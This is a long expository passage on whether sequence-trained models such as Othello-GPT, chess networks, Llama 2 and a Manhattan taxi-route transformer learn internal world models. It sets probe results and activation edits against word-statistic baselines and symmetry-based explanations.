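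Yuan and Søgaard tested whether these models had learned the same board by looking for a linear transformation that would turn one model's activations into another's. The match was close, with similarities between 0.69 and 0.97, where 1 is a perfect match. This looks like weaker evidence of a board representation than the earlier probes, though Yuan and Søgaard consider it stronger. The models they compared had learned from only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still chose illegal moves 27% to 38% of the time. Two networks might also have similar activations because both encode the list of moves. The replication shows that many designs can learn to play legally, but Li's and Nanda's interventions remain better evidence for a board.

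Chess provides a test on games played by people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained networks to predict the next character in the records of 16 million online games. The larger network, with 50 million parameters, made legal moves 99.8% of the time, and a linear probe identified the contents of 99.6% of squares, against about 75% for a random network. Karvonen then erased from the activations a piece that the network was about to move, and checked whether its moves were legal on a board with that piece removed. Before the edit, about 41% were legal, and most of the illegal moves were attempts to move the missing piece. After the edit, 92% of its moves were legal on that board. The edit also blurred the representation of other pawns, which may explain some of the remaining errors.

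The chess network also represented the players' skill. A probe could distinguish players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a random network. Weak and strong players choose different moves, so an estimate of skill helps to predict the next move. Karvonen added a "high skill" direction to the activations in games that began with 20 random moves, and the network's win rate against the weakest setting of the chess program Stockfish rose from 16.7% to 43.2%. After the random openings, the network had apparently been predicting the moves of weak players, although it could play better.

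### A bag of local rules

None of this explains how Othello-GPT works out the board. In *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024) argued that it probably has no general procedure for flipping discs. Their best guess was that it adds up many independent rules of thumb, each covering a small part of the board and usually but not always right.

One of these rules depends on a single neuron in the second layer. If a player has just moved to A4, and B4 and C4 are both occupied, the neuron pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". A4 is on the edge of the board and the other three squares follow it in a line. D4 is one of the four central squares, so it is never empty. The rule amounts to a guess that the player moved to A4 to trap the discs on B4 and C4 against one on D4. If so, "theirs" is the right label for all three squares, because it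 is now the other player's turn.

Suppose White has just played A4 and Black is about to move. The rule gives the same answer for the following three positions because it checks only whether B4 and C4 are occupied.

| B4, C4 and D4 before White's move | After White's move | Is "theirs" right? |
|---|---|---|
| black, black, white | white, white, white | for all three squares |
| black, white, black | white, white, black | for B4 and C4 only |
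| black, black, black, with E4 empty | black, black, black | for none of them |

The neuron does not respond to the same pattern elsewhere on the board. In the last position, White's move flips nothing in this line and is legal only because it traps a disc in another direction. Lin and Schonbrun's team found that when the rule misfires, the network settles on the right colours only in later layers, as other rules outweigh the mistake. Probes show the colour the network represents for a square switching back and forth between layers, as one would expect if rules of this kind were competing.

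Other neurons, mostly in later layers, respond to patterns that make one particular move legal, such as an opponent's disc between an empty square and one of the player's own discs. The game has 1,036 such patterns, and neurons in three of the later layers detected about three quarters of them almost perfectly.

*Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) automated the search by fitting a decision tree to each neuron. Each tree used a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board and the latest move to predict how active the neuron would be. The trees worked well for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in one late layer. When the researchers replaced such neurons with the corresponding trees, the network still predicted legal moves accurately, but it did much worse when they removed those neurons instead.

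Singh's team also switched off the neurons that detect a specific pattern. On squares outside the central sixteen, the probability of the move that the pattern makes legal fell to less than 1% of its former value in 7.7% of cases. When a different pattern made the same move legal, the probability fell that far in only 0.76% of cases. The neurons do what their trees describe, but the network usually has other ways to find the move. More than half of the neurons in that layer don't fit a short rule, and the team cites work on flipping mechanisms of a different kind, which span the whole board.

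### Whether local rules can make up a state model

Othello-GPT can be a "bag of heuristics" and still have a world model as defined by Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, all three of whom had worked on Othello-GPT. Their definition requires that the activations match the board under a simple readout and that the network use them. Othello-GPT meets both conditions, and the definition doesn't restrict how the network arrives at its representation, however untidy the computation is. The trees of Singh and colleagues depend on a representation of the board, because they take the contents of squares as input. They worked about as well when the researchers used the network's own representation in place of the true board. Many of the later rules therefore use the board representation rather than replace it.

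Readers who commented on the heuristics post also objected that any method would look like this in a transformer. An ordinary program for finding legal moves loops over the squares and repeats the same check, and if a machine ran all the checks at once, an observer would see only a mass of local tests. In addition, if a transformer completes the board only in its sixth layer, its early layers can't use that board when they process the next move. One reader suggested a better criterion: whether a short description could generate the whole list of rules. The network may be running one algorithm in many copies if the A4 rule has a counterpart for every line on the board, but not if the rules differ from place to place for no reason.

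A person who knows how flipping works can apply the rule to a board of any size. Nobody has found such a general rule in Othello-GPT, and its patchwork of local rules may fail in rare positions where too many of them misfire together. Even 99.6% accuracy per square means about one wrong square for every four boards. The evidence that Othello-GPT models the state of the board is strong, but the evidence that it models how moves change the board consists of its internal code for flipped discs and a collection of local updates.

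### Squares that do not affect the next move

Othello-GPT represents many discs that don't affect which moves are legal next. An optimal predictor would not need to represent these discs, since it could work them out from the list of moves once they mattered. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, traced which prediction errors lead a network to represent such discs during training.

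Take the activations at the tenth move. The error in predicting the eleventh move corrects them directly. Errors in predicting the twelfth and later moves correct them too, because the network can look back at its activations for the tenth move when it makes those predictions. Rofin's team calls this pre-caching. Finally, the network uses the same parameters at every move. If it learns to track a corner where the corner matters, it will tend to track it where it doesn't, which they call circuit sharing. The total correction to the parameters (the gradient of the training error $L$) is exactly the sum of these parts:

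$$\nabla L = \nabla L_{\text{direct}} + \nabla L_{\text{pre-cached}} + \nabla L_{\text{shared}}.$$

The researchers trained an Othello network and measured how much each part moved it towards its final representation of each square. For squares that didn't affect the next move, the direct part made no detectable contribution (95% confidence interval −4.7 to 2.7, in the measure's own units), but pre-caching (0.6 to 3.1) and circuit sharing (2.9 to 9.9) did. Probes were also less accurate on these squares than on relevant ones, and the gap grew in deeper layers. A network trained this way represents the board most accurately where the next prediction depends on it, which may be why later tests found that Othello networks tend to confuse boards with the same legal moves.

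Some tasks require pre-caching. In one, a network reads a list of random tokens, then a second list made up of the tokens that most often followed "A" in the first. A two-layer network has to mark the tokens that follow an "A" while it reads the first list, when the marks don't yet help it predict anything. When Rofin and colleagues blocked the corrections that come from later predictions, networks could not learn this task.

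### One board under several sets of rules

Changing the rules of Othello can show how closely a network's representation of the board is tied to them. In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) invented variants of the game and trained networks on equal mixtures of two versions. In one variant, only the two outermost trapped discs flip, so if a move traps three, the middle one keeps its colour. In another, trapped discs leave the board, and a player can move to any empty square next to one of their own discs. A third keeps the ordinary rules but scrambles the names of the squares.

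The networks represented the board in largely the same way across games. A probe trained on ordinary Othello could edit the board in either of the games with new rules almost as well as that game's own probe. When the square names were scrambled, the representations looked unrelated to those for ordinary Othello (similarity 0.03), but a single rotation per layer made the two sets nearly identical (0.98, against 0.68 for random data). The way the networks represent a disc on a square therefore does not depend on the square's name or on one particular flipping rule.

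Many sequences of moves can be played in both ordinary Othello and the variant that leaves the middle discs unflipped, but they lead to different boards. On these sequences, a small group of components in the middle of the network marked the squares where the games differ and influenced which game's rules the predictions followed. Among moves legal in only one of the games, the model gave 48% of the probability to those legal in ordinary Othello. By editing that group of components, Chawla's team could raise the share to 68% or lower it to 1%.

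The game in which discs disappear gave a different result. Of 20 million random games under its rules, only about 19 would still be legal in ordinary Othello after ten moves. Given a list of moves legal in both games, the network treated it as ordinary Othello. A probe for the ordinary board was about 99% accurate, while a probe for the other game's board fell to 67%. Discarding the second board is reasonable for a predictor, since the list is far more likely to come from ordinary Othello. But it means the network models only the situations that were likely in training, not every situation the moves allow.

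Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, tested how well the original Othello-GPT follows the rules over a whole game. They had it generate 1,000 games by sampling each move from its predicted probabilities, and 885 contained no illegal move. Sampling is a harder test than checking only the most probable move, because a tiny chance of an illegal move at each step adds up over nearly 60 moves.

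They then replaced single moves in legal games with illegal ones. A linear probe on the activations could tell legal from illegal moves with 89% accuracy. A second probe, which also identified the type of violation (an occupied square, no trapped disc, or a move that only the opponent could make), was right 78% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. The researchers also built a detector that needed no labelled examples. It measures how much the activations change from one move to the next, which tends to be less than usual after an illegal move. Given one illegal and one legal move chosen at random, it picked out the illegal one 68% of the time, or 75% when the researchers first re-expressed the activations using a smaller number of active features.

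These results don't yet establish a dynamics model. A move's legality depends on the board before it, so a state model and a legality test would be enough to detect a violation. Othello-GPT's training data also contained no illegal moves, so the detector may be picking up unfamiliar input in general. Cao's team did not intervene on the rules and leaves causal claims to later work.

### What carries over to language

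Othello-GPT shows that training on sequences of symbols can produce more than statistics about those symbols. It is less informative about whether language competence requires a world model. A language model can write a sentence that is grammatical but false, such as "The piano is left of Ali" when the piano is on the right. Othello has no equivalent, because a move is legal only if it fits the board, so a network can't master legal play while ignoring the state of the board.

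Othello is also unusually favourable to state tracking. The list of moves is complete and correct, and the rules determine a single board from it. In the random games, the board alone decides which moves can come next, so training rewards little besides tracking it. The network has some 25 million parameters to model 64 squares, whereas a language model has to spread its capacity over countless subjects. People who write about a city or an illness also leave out most of the facts, get some wrong and disagree about others. Karvonen's chess records are a little closer to ordinary text, because the moves depend on the players' habits and skill as well as on the board.

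Rofin's team also studied small language models trained on the *TinyStories* collection. In some of them, they blocked pre-caching, so that no word's activations could be trained to help with later predictions. These models predicted the stories much worse, with an average loss of 3.29 against 2.53 for normal models. Yet probes found parts of speech and grammatical relations about equally well in both. Models seem to learn this simple kind of grammar even when it can only help predict the very next word, while a coherent story also requires information that becomes useful only later. Most of that information has not been identified. The only feature in the study that did depend on pre-caching was how far into the story a word came, which is much less than a model of the story's characters and events.

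## Is the map of places in the model or already in the text?

Researchers know the true latitude and longitude of every place, so they can check a network against them, as they can with the positions in a board game. Places also come up often in ordinary prose, unlike Othello moves. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) tried to extract "an actual map of the world" from models trained on text.

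### Coordinates inside Llama 2

They compiled three lists of places: 39,585 around the world, 29,997 in the United States and 19,838 in New York City. Three more lists contained historical figures with the year they died; songs, films and books with their release dates; and newspaper headlines with their publication dates. They ran each entry through versions of Llama 2 with 7 to 70 billion parameters and recorded the activations at its last token. They then tested whether linear probes could use these activations to predict the coordinates or dates of entries that hadn't been used to train the probes.

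$R^2$ measures the probes' accuracy. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that always guesses the average. On the largest model, the probes scored 0.91 for places around the world, 0.84 for years of death and 0.75 for headlines, but only 0.36 for places in New York City. Smaller models scored lower on every list.

Gurnee and Tegmark pointed out that a probe could score well even if the activations contained only a label for each place's country. The probe could learn to turn the label "Peru" into Peru's coordinates, and most places are close to the middle of their country relative to the size of the world. The map would then be in the probe, not in the model. To test this, they left one country at a time out of the probe's training data. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself.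 On the largest model, this share rose from 7% to 16% when the place's country was omitted, compared with 50% for guessing. The probes tended to put an omitted country in the right direction but at the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark considered this weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe has to convert into ours.

Gurnee and Tegmark also looked for single neurons that do the same job as the probes. In the smallest model, they found one that tracked release dates. They gave the model prompts saying that a song, film or book "was written in 19" and held the neuron at various values. In all three cases, this changed the decade the model predicted. Their test for places was cruder. They held a place neuron at zero and looked for the words in Wikipedia articles that the model then predicted much worse. For one neuron, these were mostly codes for types of climate.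 For another, the word was often "Europe", as in a sentence calling Mount Etna one of the tallest active volcanoes in Europe. The model evidently uses these neurons when it writes about regions and climates. But Gurnee and Tegmark did not change a city's position on the model's internal map and check whether its statements about the city changed to match.

### Cities that appear together in print

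The main objection to this map, that it is already in the text, predates Llama 2. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, tested the idea that "cities that are located together are debated together". They took 50 large American cities and samples from three newspapers, and measured how similar the paragraphs mentioning one city were to those mentioning another. They then used a standard statistical procedure to place the cities on a flat sheet, with similar ones close together. Positions along one side of the sheet correlated with true longitude at between 0.29 and 0.61, depending on the newspaper, and positions along the other side correlated with latitude at between 0.32 and 0.44. Raw counts of how often two city names appeared within a few words of each other in a trillion words of text gave a similar result (0.36 and 0.32). These maps were less accurate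 than those of 28 students in Memphis who marked the same cities on a blank sheet. The students' average positions correlated with the true ones at more than 0.8.

Better methods produce a more accurate map. In *Grounding the Ungrounded*, Recchia and Louwerse (2014) raised the correlation above 0.6 by adjusting the statistical settings. They then supplied the true positions of 1,283 other American towns and cities, and estimated the position of each of the 50 cities by averaging the positions of the places whose names were most strongly associated with it. This raised the correlation to between 0.78 and 0.91. The second method is the fairer comparison with Gurnee and Tegmark, because their probes also learn from thousands of true positions. *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (2022) notes that without any true positions, the statistics would fit equally well if north and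 south were swapped.

In *World Properties without World Models* (2026), Barenholtz, the psychologist who denies that language models store a model of the world, repeated the comparison on Gurnee and Tegmark's lists. His baseline was word vectors, which are fixed lists of numbers that summarize which other words a word tends to appear with. Averaging the vectors of the words in a place's name predicted its coordinates with an $R^2$ of 0.50 to 0.59. More precise vectors, one for each Wikipedia article, reached 0.79, compared with about 0.9 for the smallest Llama 2 model on the same places. The Llama model was still much more accurate in kilometres, with half of its predictions within 758 km of the true location, compared with 2,448 km for the article vectors.

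Barenholtz argues that most of Llama's advantage comes from putting places in the right country. Knowing only each place's country, and guessing the average position of places there, would be enough to score at least 0.96. Within countries, Llama's predicted latitudes correlated with the true ones at only 0.35, though that was well above the 0.06 for one common set of word vectors.

Another of Barenholtz's results fits this argument less well. Barenholtz removed from Llama's activations everything that a linear function could predict from a place's country. A new probe on what was left still ordered places within countries, with correlations of 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. Also removing what the word vectors could predict lowered these only to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama's activations contain some information about where places lie within countries that a linear function can't recover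 from the word vectors.

### Why months form a circle

These comparisons show that word statistics contain a map but not why they do. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, explained this with a proof in February 2026. It starts from a table with one entry for every pair of words. If $P_i$ is the frequency of word $i$ and $P_{ij}$ is how often words $i$ and $j$ occur near each other, the entry is

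$$M_{ij} = \frac{P_{ij} - P_iP_j}{\tfrac{1}{2}(P_{ij} + P_iP_j)}.$$

The pointwise mutual information of two words is positive if they occur together more often than chance would predict, and negative if they occur together less often. Simple word-vector programs such as word2vec learn vectors that approximately reproduce a table of these values. Multiplying the vectors of two words number by number and adding up the results gives roughly the table's entry for that pair.

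Now take the 12 months, and assume that the entry for two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year. January and February then have the same entry as November and December, or as December and January. We can write the entry for months $d$ apart as $C(d)$, and give each month an angle $\theta$ on a clock face, 30 degrees after the previous one. If we multiply each entry in the row for month $i$ by the cosine of the other month's angle and add everything up, we get

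$$\sum_d C(d)\cos(\theta_i + \theta_d) = \cos\theta_i \sum_d C(d)\cos\theta_d \;-\; \sin\theta_i \sum_d C(d)\sin\theta_d .$$

The last sum is zero, because $C$ is the same for a month $d$ steps ahead as for one $d$ steps behind, while the sine changes sign. What remains is $\lambda\cos\theta_i$, where $\lambda$ is the same number for every month. A cosine wave thus passes through the table unchanged except for its size, and so does a sine wave. The same is true of waves that go through two, three or more cycles a year, each with its own $\lambda$. The whole table is a sum of such waves, weighted by their $\lambda$s, so the vectors that reproduce it consist of waves too. Apart from a constant, the coordinates of month $i$ are

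$$\left(\sqrt{\lambda_1}\cos\theta_i,\; \sqrt{\lambda_1}\sin\theta_i,\; \sqrt{\lambda_2}\cos 2\theta_i,\; \sqrt{\lambda_2}\sin 2\theta_i,\; \dots\right).$$

The first two coordinates put the months on a circle, and they dominate if entries fall smoothly as months get further apart. Suppose the entry is 1 for a month with itself and drops by 1/3 with each month of separation, reaching −1 for months half a year apart. Then $\lambda$ is 4.98 for the yearly wave and at most 0.67 for any faster one. A plot of the two largest dimensions of these vectors shows a circle, as other researchers had seen in the activations of language models.

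The argument for places is similar, with waves running across a map in two directions. The slowest waves change gradually from one side to the other, and a linear probe can add a few of them together to approximate latitude or longitude. Karkada and colleagues proved this for evenly spaced points. For American states, which are not evenly spaced, they calculated the waves numerically and found similar patterns in word vectors and a large language model.

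The theorems are about word-vector programs, not transformers, which can also use context. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) suggests why the result carries over to transformers. In real transformers, how tokens draw on one another on average correlates strongly with how often they occur together.

### Deleting the months

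If the circle came only from how often months appear with other months, it should disappear without those counts. Karkada and colleagues took a table of 25,000 words from the English Wikipedia and removed all the entries for pairs of months, as if no sentence had ever mentioned two of them. The vectors they computed from the remaining entries still arranged the months in a circle, in the right order. (They left May out of this plot.)

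The circle survives because the time of year affects many other words. "Ski" appears with "December" more often than with "August", and "beach" does the opposite. A few strongly seasonal words were enough to put the months in order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not. Karkada and colleagues also proved that the yearly wave's $\lambda$ grows in proportion to the number of seasonal words. Removing the 144 entries for pairs of months therefore hardly changes the circle when the vocabulary is large.

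In October 2026, Storan, Tolias and Miolane's *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* extended the proof from shifts along a line or a circle to other symmetries. In 371 chorales by Bach, for example, how often two chords occur near each other stays roughly the same if both chords move up or down by the same interval, or if both are turned upside down, which exchanges major and minor. The theory predicts that chord vectors should form two interleaved circles, and the vectors computed from the chorales matched this almost perfectly (a similarity of 0.98). For the night sky, the symmetry is rotation of a sphere. Storan and colleagues recovered a rough arrangement of celestial objects from word counts in only four astronomy books, and they found the predicted wave patterns in five of the seven language models they examined.

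### What a probe has to beat

All this makes it hard to say how impressive a probe score is. In October 2026, Garg, in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposed comparing each score with two reference points. The *floor* is what simple features of the input already predict, and the *ceiling* is what one could predict from the full input. The share of the gap that a probe recovers is

$$U = \frac{R^2_{\text{probe}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}{R^2_{\text{ceiling}} - R^2_{\text{floor}}}.$$

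For Gurnee and Tegmark's places, Garg calculated the floor from counts of two- to four-letter sequences in the names and set the ceiling to 1.

| Places | Floor | Llama 2, smallest | Llama 2, largest | Share of the gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| World | 0.61 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 69–77% |
| United States | 0.46 | 0.80 | 0.86 | 63–75% |
| New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.36 | nothing beyond the margin of error |

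Spelling predicts so much partly because it reflects language, and partly because about a quarter of the names on the world list included a state or province, as in "Iowa's Dallas County". Many of the New York names contain a borough or a number, which according to Garg could explain the published scores even if the model has no map of the city.

Garg's floor addresses a different objection from Barenholtz's. A model that beats it must have learned something about places that can't be inferred from their names, but it could still have learned this from word statistics. If we use Barenholtz's article vectors as the floor in Garg's formula, the smallest Llama model recovers only about half of the gap.

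The method also clarifies the Othello experiments. Garg's floor for Othello comes from a program that records which player placed each disc but never flips any. It gets 80% of squares right, while a linear probe for black and white discs gets only 74%, so the probe's score is no evidence that the network tracks the flips. When the labels are "mine" and "theirs", the floor is 81% and a linear probe reaches 99%, closing 92% of the gap. This supports the conclusion Nanda and colleagues drew from their interventions.

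### Above, below and behind

A model can build up a map of the world's cities over its whole training. A text can also describe an arrangement that is new to the model, such as a cup above a table and a book to the left of the cup. For *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025) generated such descriptions from 61 objects and ran them through a three-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 model. Linear probes identified the relation between two objects almost perfectly. By Garg's standard this result means little, because the description states the relation, and a program that searched the text for the word "above" would do just as well.

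Their evidence on geometry is more interesting but also has problems. In a model with a real sense of space, "above" and "below" should be opposite directions, and adding "above" to "right" should give "diagonally above and to the right". The sums matched the model's diagonal directions to within 6 degrees on average, but only after the researchers had reduced the activations to a few dimensions. In the full activations, the average difference was 67 degrees.

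Tehenan and colleagues then asked the model where the object was and added the direction for one relation to the activations just before it answered. The model gave the intended answer in every trial for "above", "below" and "left", in 79% for "right", in 62% for "in front", but in only 5% for "behind". The overall success rate was 74.3%.

These interventions changed the output, but the researchers counted a trial as a success if the answer contained the intended word. Pushing a model towards "above" could make it say "above" without changing where it represents the cup. A stronger test would use a question whose answer doesn't name the relation. If a book lies beside the cup and the edit moves the cup from above the table to below it, the model's answers should imply that the book is below the table too.

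### Does it matter where the map came from?

One could conclude that the map in Llama 2 only reflects word statistics and doesn't model anything, because word vectors contain a blurred version of it and involve no computation about places. The proof by Karkada and colleagues also shows that circles and coordinates appear in vectors trained only to reproduce a table of counts, whether or not anything uses them. Barenholtz claims that successful decoding cannot establish a world model, but not that this rules one out.

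The same proof supports the opposite reading. The counts have this structure because the world does. People write about skiing in winter, and they mention neighbouring cities together because events often affect both. The months stayed in a circle after the deletion because a single hidden fact, the time of year, influences words across the vocabulary. A learner that recovers this fact from its effects has found out what produces the text, as Sutskever said a good predictor must. Karkada and colleagues describe such results as a form of perceptual grounding.

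The second reading seems right about where models come from. A surveyor can draw a good map from a table of distances without visiting any of the towns, and nobody would dismiss the map as just a summary of the table. Othello-GPT's model of the board also comes entirely from lists of moves. Hardly anything would count as a model if we excluded whatever a learner had inferred from data.

A world model must also be learned, meaning that no equally simple function could read it off the input, which here is a place's name. Garg's results suggest that the world map meets this condition and the map of New York does not. Word statistics contain a map too, but that doesn't by itself disqualify the one in Llama, because those statistics are a property of the training data as a whole, not of the name.

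But the first reading is right about what the probes can prove. A file of word vectors contains a map in the same sense that Llama's activations do, and the file does nothing with it. To show that a language model has more than such a file does, researchers have to show that the model uses the map.

### What using the map would look like

Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, divides this into two questions. The first is whether a model's later processing responds to relations between its internal states, such as the distance between its activations for two cities. Williams cites an experiment by Jack Merullo, Carsten Eickhoff and Ellie Pavlick that comes close to showing this. In a model answering questions about capitals, they found a vector that turned "Poland" into "Warsaw" when added to the activations.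 The same vector often turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases.

The second question is whether the model succeeds because its internal map matches the world, or because the map matches the way people use words, which happens to match the world. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków but the news travels slowly. "Warsaw" would still be the right prediction of what people will write, even though it is the wrong answer about Poland. Training on text alone rewards predicting what people write, so on this view it favours a map that matches word use. Williams still thinks that text-trained models could represent the world, and notes that further training on human ratings changes what counts as success.

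This distinction matters less for whether fluent writing needs a world model, because the same internal structure serves both purposes as long as what people write about Poland is mostly true. The first question is more pressing, and an experiment could answer it.

Suppose researchers shift a model's activations for Naples along the probe's latitude direction until the probe places the city well north of Rome. If the model uses its map, its answers should now put Naples north of Rome and closer to Ancona than to Salerno, while the answer about which language people speak there should still be Italian. Country labels could not produce the changed answers, because Naples is still in Italy. Remembered sentences could not produce them either, because people don't write that Naples is north of Rome. The edits to Othello-GPT were convincing for the same reason, since the network predicted legal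 moves for boards that no game could have produced.

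## Do wrong routes and wrong forces show that a model has no map?

Researchers could test a model's internal map by shifting Naples on it. They can also give the model tasks that need a good map and study its mistakes. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, did this with taxi routes through Manhattan. Their best model almost always chose a legal turn, but they concluded that it was very far from recovering the street map. In September 2026, other researchers looked inside the same model and found an accurate map.

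### Taxi routes as text

Vafa and colleagues took the pickup and drop-off points of real taxi rides and generated routes between them on a map of Manhattan with 4,580 intersections. They wrote each route as a string of tokens: the starting intersection, the destination, a list of directions such as "N NW E", and an end token. They then trained transformers to predict the next token in these strings. The training data included no coordinates and no list of which intersections the streets connect.

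Some models learned from shortest paths, and others from shortest paths computed after the researchers randomly altered street lengths to imitate traffic. A third group learned from random walks, which wander through the city on the way to the destination. After training on 91 million random walks, a model with 1.5 billion parameters chose legal turns at least 99% of the time. A linear probe could also identify the taxi's current intersection from the model's activations with 99% accuracy.

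Legal turns are weak evidence of a map, though. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four on a board seven columns wide and 1,000 rows high. Players can drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that picks columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because hardly any columns are full until the very end.

### Two routes to one corner

A better test looks further ahead. Suppose one taxi drives north and then east, another drives east and then north, and both arrive at the same corner with the same destination. How they got there makes no difference to where they can go next. Let $q(s)$ be the state that a route $s$ leads to, meaning the current corner together with the destination, and let $L(s)$ be the set of continuations a model accepts after that route. A model with the right map should satisfy

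$$q(s_1) = q(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; L(s_1) = L(s_2).$$

The researchers check this with the compression test. They have the model continue the first route 30 times, then check whether it accepts the same continuations after the second route. A turn counts as accepted if the model gives it a probability above 1%, and the pair of routes fails if even one turn is rejected.

The distinction test covers the opposite case, in which two corners are different. They must allow different continuations, though the difference may show only after several turns. The test measures how many of these differences the model captures.

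Finally, the researchers tested the models with detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with a random legal turn that still left a way to reach the destination in time.

| Training routes | Compression score | Differences picked up | Valid routes with 10% detours | Valid routes with 75% detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 0.10 | 20% | 8% | 0% |
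| Shortest paths with traffic | 0.05 | 24% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 0.50 | 100% | 100% | 74% |

Forcing the turn that the model rated least likely, instead of a random one, lowered the last figure from 74% to 51%. A transformer can do well on the compression test, since Othello-GPT scored 0.98 after training on random games, but the version trained on championship games scored 0.

Vafa and colleagues also drew the map that the random-walk model's routes implied. They had the model generate 6,400 routes and traced them on the real streets as far as possible. Whenever the model made an impossible turn, they added a new street, choosing the one that allowed the most of the turns that followed. The finished map had streets running in directions that contradicted their labels, and flyovers above other streets. To test whether the model had the right map and only made occasional errors, the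 researchers took correct routes and corrupted them at random, at the model's error rate. The map they drew from these routes was much closer to the real one.

### The map inside the model

Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) re-examined the random-walk model in *World Modeling in Transformers*. For each intersection, they averaged the model's activations over many visits and subtracted the average for all intersections, which left a direction characteristic of that intersection. To locate a taxi on a new ride, they checked which intersection's average was closest to the current activations. In the model's 18th layer, this method identified 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy.

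They then tested whether the model uses this information, with an edit much like the one imagined for Naples. They chose pairs of corners that were each one move from the destination but required different moves. While the taxi was at one corner, they subtracted the direction representing that corner from the activations and added the direction representing the other. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the move that would have been right from the other corner. It never did so without the edit, and edits with random corners produced that move only 8% of the time.

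A map also has to show how places are connected. To test this, Beckmann and colleagues added the direction representing one intersection to otherwise neutral activations, gave the model a move, and measured which of 4,516 intersections became more strongly represented. The intersection at the other end of the street gained the most for 76.6% of the streets tested, and was among the top five for 93.3%. This is better evidence of a dynamics model than anything from Othello-GPT, because the experiment supplies a state and an action and finds the next state in the model's activations.

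The activations also contain a pattern that encodes the direction of the destination. When the researchers removed it, more than 99% of moves were still legal, but the share of long rides that reached their destination fell from 94% to 23%.

### How an accurate map can lead to impossible turns

Each layer of the model has 1,600 activations per token, and 244 dimensions hold 90% of the variation among the intersections. The directions for thousands of intersections can't all be at right angles to one another in so small a space. The angle between an intersection's direction and its nearest neighbour's averages 48 degrees. Researchers call this overlapping storage "superposition".

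The overlap makes it possible to mistake one corner for another. Let $w$ be the strength with which the activations encode the true corner, and let $\theta$ be the angle between its direction and that of a wrong corner. The true corner scores $w + n_0$ and the wrong one $w\cos\theta + n_1$, where $n_0$ and $n_1$ are noise from whatever else the activations contain. The wrong corner comes out ahead if

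$$n_1 - n_0 > w(1 - \cos\theta).$$

For a typical nearest neighbour, $\cos\theta$ is about 0.67, so the true corner's lead is about a third of $w$. The median $w$ was 360 in slips from which the model recovered, a lead of about 120, but only 171 in the worst group of failures, a lead of 57. Noise was typically between 50 and 60 even in mild cases. When the lead is that close to the noise, one of the thousands of wrong corners will sometimes win.

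Many of these slips are harmless because intersections with the same legal moves tend to have similar directions. If a taxi is at an intersection that allows only north and east, the model is most likely to confuse it with another such intersection, so the next move is still legal. The model also uses its record of recent positions to help it find the right intersection again.

The signal is weakest on long, unfamiliar rides. The start and destination of the 6,400 routes used to reconstruct the map were typically 32 moves apart, compared with 9 in the training data. In only 0.1% of training positions has a taxi already made 60 moves while still being at least 20 from its destination. When Beckmann and colleagues generated rides between similarly distant points, such positions made up 5.4% of the total but accounted for 57% of the illegal moves.

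This probably also explains why random corruption produced a better map than the model did. The model's errors follow a pattern. A turn that is impossible at the taxi's real corner is often legal at the corner the model has confused it with, and the turns that follow may fit the wrong corner too. The reconstruction then has to add a nonexistent street between the two corners.

To correct the interference, the researchers added the direction for the true corner to the model's activations after every move. The share of long rides without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. When the detours were the least likely turns, the share of successful rides rose from 63.1% to 71.9% in their run of the test. The compression score rose from 0.52 to 0.69. Interference accounts for a good part of the failures, but more than a quarter of the detour rides still failed, so either this repair was incomplete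 or something else also causes failures.

### What the compression test measured

A low compression score doesn't necessarily mean that the model fails to recognize a corner when it reaches it by a different route. Beckmann and colleagues checked 146 pairs of routes, including 94 that had failed the compression test. In every pair, the model's activations identified the right corner at the end of both routes.

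The model's errors came later in the continuations. If the destination is far away, a typical continuation has about 85 moves, so 30 continuations contain some 2,500 moves, and the pair fails if the model rejects even one of them. When the researchers kept the two routes fixed and changed only the destination, the score was 0.98 for destinations up to four moves away and 0.17 for those more than 60 moves away, although the activations still identified the right corner in 419 of 420 cases. The test had mostly measured whether the model could keep track of its position over a long route.

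Since the pair fails, the model must treat the two routes differently at some point, but the cause is not that it starts from two different places on its map.

### Why the training routes matter

The method that worked for 99.6% of intersections in the random-walk model worked for only 12.7% in the model trained on plain shortest paths and 17.1% in the one trained on shortest paths that account for traffic. The method may explain some of this gap, because Vafa and colleagues had trained probes that found the current intersection in the two shortest-path models more than 90% of the time. But the probes that Beckmann and colleagues trained to predict where each street leads were right for only 24% and 12% of moves in those models, compared with 89% in the random-walk model, so the original criticism largely holds for both.

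The difference makes sense because predicting a random walk takes more knowledge of the map than predicting a shortest path. Almost any legal turn can come next on a random walk, so a good predictor has to know all the legal turns at every corner. On a shortest path, the direction of the destination narrows the choice, so a model can do well while knowing little about streets that no efficient driver would take.

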